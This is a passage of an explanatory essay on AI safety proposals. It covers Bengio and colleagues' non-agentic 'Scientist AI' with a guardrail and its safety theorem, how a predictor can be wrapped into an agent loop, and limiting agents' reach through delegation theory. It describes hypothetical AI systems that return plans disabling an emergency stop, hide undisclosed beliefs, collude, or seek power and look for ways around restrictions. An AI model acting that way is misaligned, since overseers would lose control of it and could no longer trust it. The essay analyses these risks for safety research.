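where Q is the Predictor's estimated probability, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a threshold that people choose. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69, and raising it from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block both. An answer that added 0.1 would pass. If a hundred of these increases simply added up, they would raise a risk of one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that safe individual answers don't guarantee a safe sequence, and treat the safety of the whole sequence as a further condition.

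#### The safety argument

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount. The main theorem sorts possible Predictors into groups with similar training scores and shows that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, because nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

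The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot can cause severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). Bengio and his co-authors offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small only because of that assumption. One neural network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single misunderstanding, such as mistaking a user's growing isolation for healthy self-reliance, could cause every mistake. If one Predictor in a hundred had that misunderstanding, R would be about 0.01. Training should correct some such misunderstandings, but the argument holds only if they are rare even among Predictors with equally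 good scores. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors commonly vary.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That is accurate, but the conditions assume answers to most of the important questions. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to future work. As of the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the methods for learning theories only in specific domains, with theories short enough for much smaller networks than leading AI systems use.

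It is also hard to tell whether such a system reports what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes saying what is true from saying what one believes, and warns that rewarding true answers in training may still produce a system that is dishonest in new situations. Scientist AI would have to state its reasons in ordinary language, and training would penalise reasons that don't support its conclusions. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

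### Turning a tool into an agent

Even a perfectly honest Predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could give a short program a goal and have it repeatedly choose

the action a that maximises Q(goal | observations so far, do(a)),

where do(a) means that the program carries out a. After each action, the program adds the result to the observations and asks again. The Predictor has no goal and needs no memory, but the combined system has both. It would also pass the intervention test for agents, because if the effects of its actions changed and the Predictor learned of this, it would choose differently. The 2025 proposal explicitly warns that users could do this, deliberately or by accident.

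In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that people will have strong reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. One reason is speed. If a tool takes two seconds to suggest each step and a person takes 58 seconds to approve it, removing the person makes the work 30 times faster. The other reason is that a system can learn more from the same effort if it can choose what to look at, what to compute and which experiments to run. The rapid growth in the number of agents that OpenAI's researchers run suggests that at least the first reason is strong.

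Bengio and colleagues reply that the system as a whole can act without the Predictor becoming an agent. The Scaffold can search databases or run simulations under rules that people have checked, and developers can add the results to the data for a later Predictor. This is a good answer to the claim that a system without goals can't gather information, but a weaker one to the claim about competition, because a rival could also train its model directly on how well its actions turn out. Scientist AI rules out such training, and nobody has shown how much this would reduce performance. With this reply, Bengio and colleagues also give up on building a complete system without agency. The remaining, more modest advantage is that people can read the system's goal in its code instead of inferring it from a network's weights.

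#### Plans that act like agents

A planner could have dangerous effects even without a loop that lets it act on its plans, because a hard search for whatever works can turn up harmful plans. Suppose a manager asks for the plan most likely to make a factory meet its quota. One plan has a 97 per cent chance of success, and the same plan with the emergency stop disabled has a 99 per cent chance. A system that searches for the best plan will return the second, although it has no goals for the factory and would do nothing if the manager ignored its answer. If the manager carries out the plan without reading it closely, the result is much the same as if an agent had resisted being switched off.

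One can reduce this danger by asking a system to predict what a careful engineer would propose, rather than to find the plan with the highest chance of success. The system is then less likely to suggest disabling the emergency stop. A Predictor can also estimate each plan's side effects if someone asks about them. Most real plans have to be revised as circumstances change, which gives the people carrying out a long plan chances to notice a bad step. The need for revision also gives them a reason to let the planner respond to events by itself, which would put it back in a loop.

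Bengio and his co-authors would have the guardrail check such plans, and they require it to be at least as capable as the system it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system. It also argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to an AI more powerful than the filter. One possible answer to the first objection is that the untrusted system may belong to somebody else, or may be better at finding plans than a system that only estimates probabilities. Either would justify having a guardrail, but not relying on it alone.

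#### Power without goals

People can still use a system with no goals of its own to do harm. According to the 2025 proposal, they could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda, and dealing with this requires laws and international agreements as well as technical measures. Removing a system's goals might make misuse easier, because a system that didn't care how people used its answers would have no reason of its own to refuse.

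People could also come to depend on the Predictor, and they might well rely more on an honest, disinterested system than on one they distrusted. Its influence would then grow without the system seeking any. If hospitals, banks and ministries all consulted the same Predictor, an honest mistake could affect all of them at once. The safety theorem doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data.

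### Limiting power instead

The alternative is to let a system pursue goals but restrict what it can do. A self-driving car has a destination and plans how to get there, but it can't open a bank account. The 2025 proposal suggests that narrow agents like this might be safe if their knowledge and actions stay within one specialised domain, though it warns that several of them could collude.

How much to restrict an agent depends on what it would do with its options. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a person should delegate decisions to an agent whose values differ from their own. It considers how closely the agent's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", meaning the acts available to it. Reach is close to power, but it also affects which decisions the agent will face. For example,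 an AI might enter automated negotiations with higher stakes than any its owner would have encountered.

One example isolates the effect of reach by comparing Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values. Each faces a randomly chosen box and can either open it and receive one of the listed payoffs at random, or leave it closed and receive nothing. Alice can reach only the first three boxes.

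| Possible payoffs | Average payoff if opened | Decision | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | open | both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | open | both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | leave closed | both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | open | Bob |
| always 5 | 5.00 | open | Bob |

Herrmann and colleagues score each person by the expected cost of mistakes minus the expected gain from correct openings, so lower is better. A mistake means opening a box that loses money or leaving one that would have paid. Alice scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and Bob scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57. Alice earns an average of 0.67 per box and Bob earns 1.90, so she should delegate to him for any fee below 1.23.

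In the same example, limiting reach can make a hostile agent safe. If Bob wanted Alice to lose money but could reach only the last two boxes, he could do no worse than leave them closed. If he could also reach the third, he could open it whenever it came up and cost her 1.67 on average. Alice can choose which boxes to give Bob without knowing what he wants. The example is convenient, though, because the safest boxes are also the most valuable. An agent that pays a company's bills, by contrast, needs access to the company's money, which is what a hostile agent would want.

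#### Trusting an agent with some decisions

Trusting an agent with every decision requires much stricter conditions. Under some technical assumptions, Herrmann and his co-authors prove that it makes sense only if the person trusting the agent would share its preferences between all available acts after learning exactly what it believes and values. Hardly any real agent would meet this condition.

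Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 60 or 40 per cent chance of rain, and Alice knows that he is underconfident. It always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40. Alice has no other information, so she thinks rain is as likely as not. He decides whether to buy her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.5, he buys it only when it will rain, which earns her an average of 0.25, compared with zero if she decided for herself. At 0.9, he never buys it, although she would want it if she knew his forecast was 60. Even so, delegating earns her at least as much on average as deciding for herself at every price. She can therefore leave these bets to him without agreeing with all his choices.

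This supports giving AI agents specific permissions instead of general ones. But it may be hard to predict what an agent could do with them. Bengio and his co-authors note that the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely, so confining an AI to the internet limits it very little. Even an AI in a sealed computer can affect the world through what it tells its operators. And if its goals give it a reason to seek more power, it may look for ways around the restrictions.

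### Which risks each approach leaves

| Risk | Reducing agency | Limiting power |
|---|---|---|
| The system seeks power | Removes the motive, unless someone adds a goal | Leaves the motive but makes success less likely |
| People misuse the system | Has little effect, and may remove a reason to refuse | Reduces the harm they can do with it |
| The system makes a mistake or breaks down | Has little effect | Reduces the damage |
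| People come to depend on the system | Has little effect, and may increase trust in it | Helps if the limits keep it out of essential work |

Limiting power helps with more of these risks than reducing agency does, but it usually takes away more of the system's usefulness. Reducing agency could preserve more of the benefits if the strong tools hypothesis is right. It mainly addresses the first risk, the one that gets worse if a system becomes better than people at finding ways around restrictions.

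It makes sense to use both safeguards because one may work if the other fails, which is also why Bengio and his co-authors restrict two pillars. If each safeguard failed one time in 100, independently of the other, both would fail together only one time in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent, because a company that puts a Predictor in a loop will probably also give it the access it needs to act.
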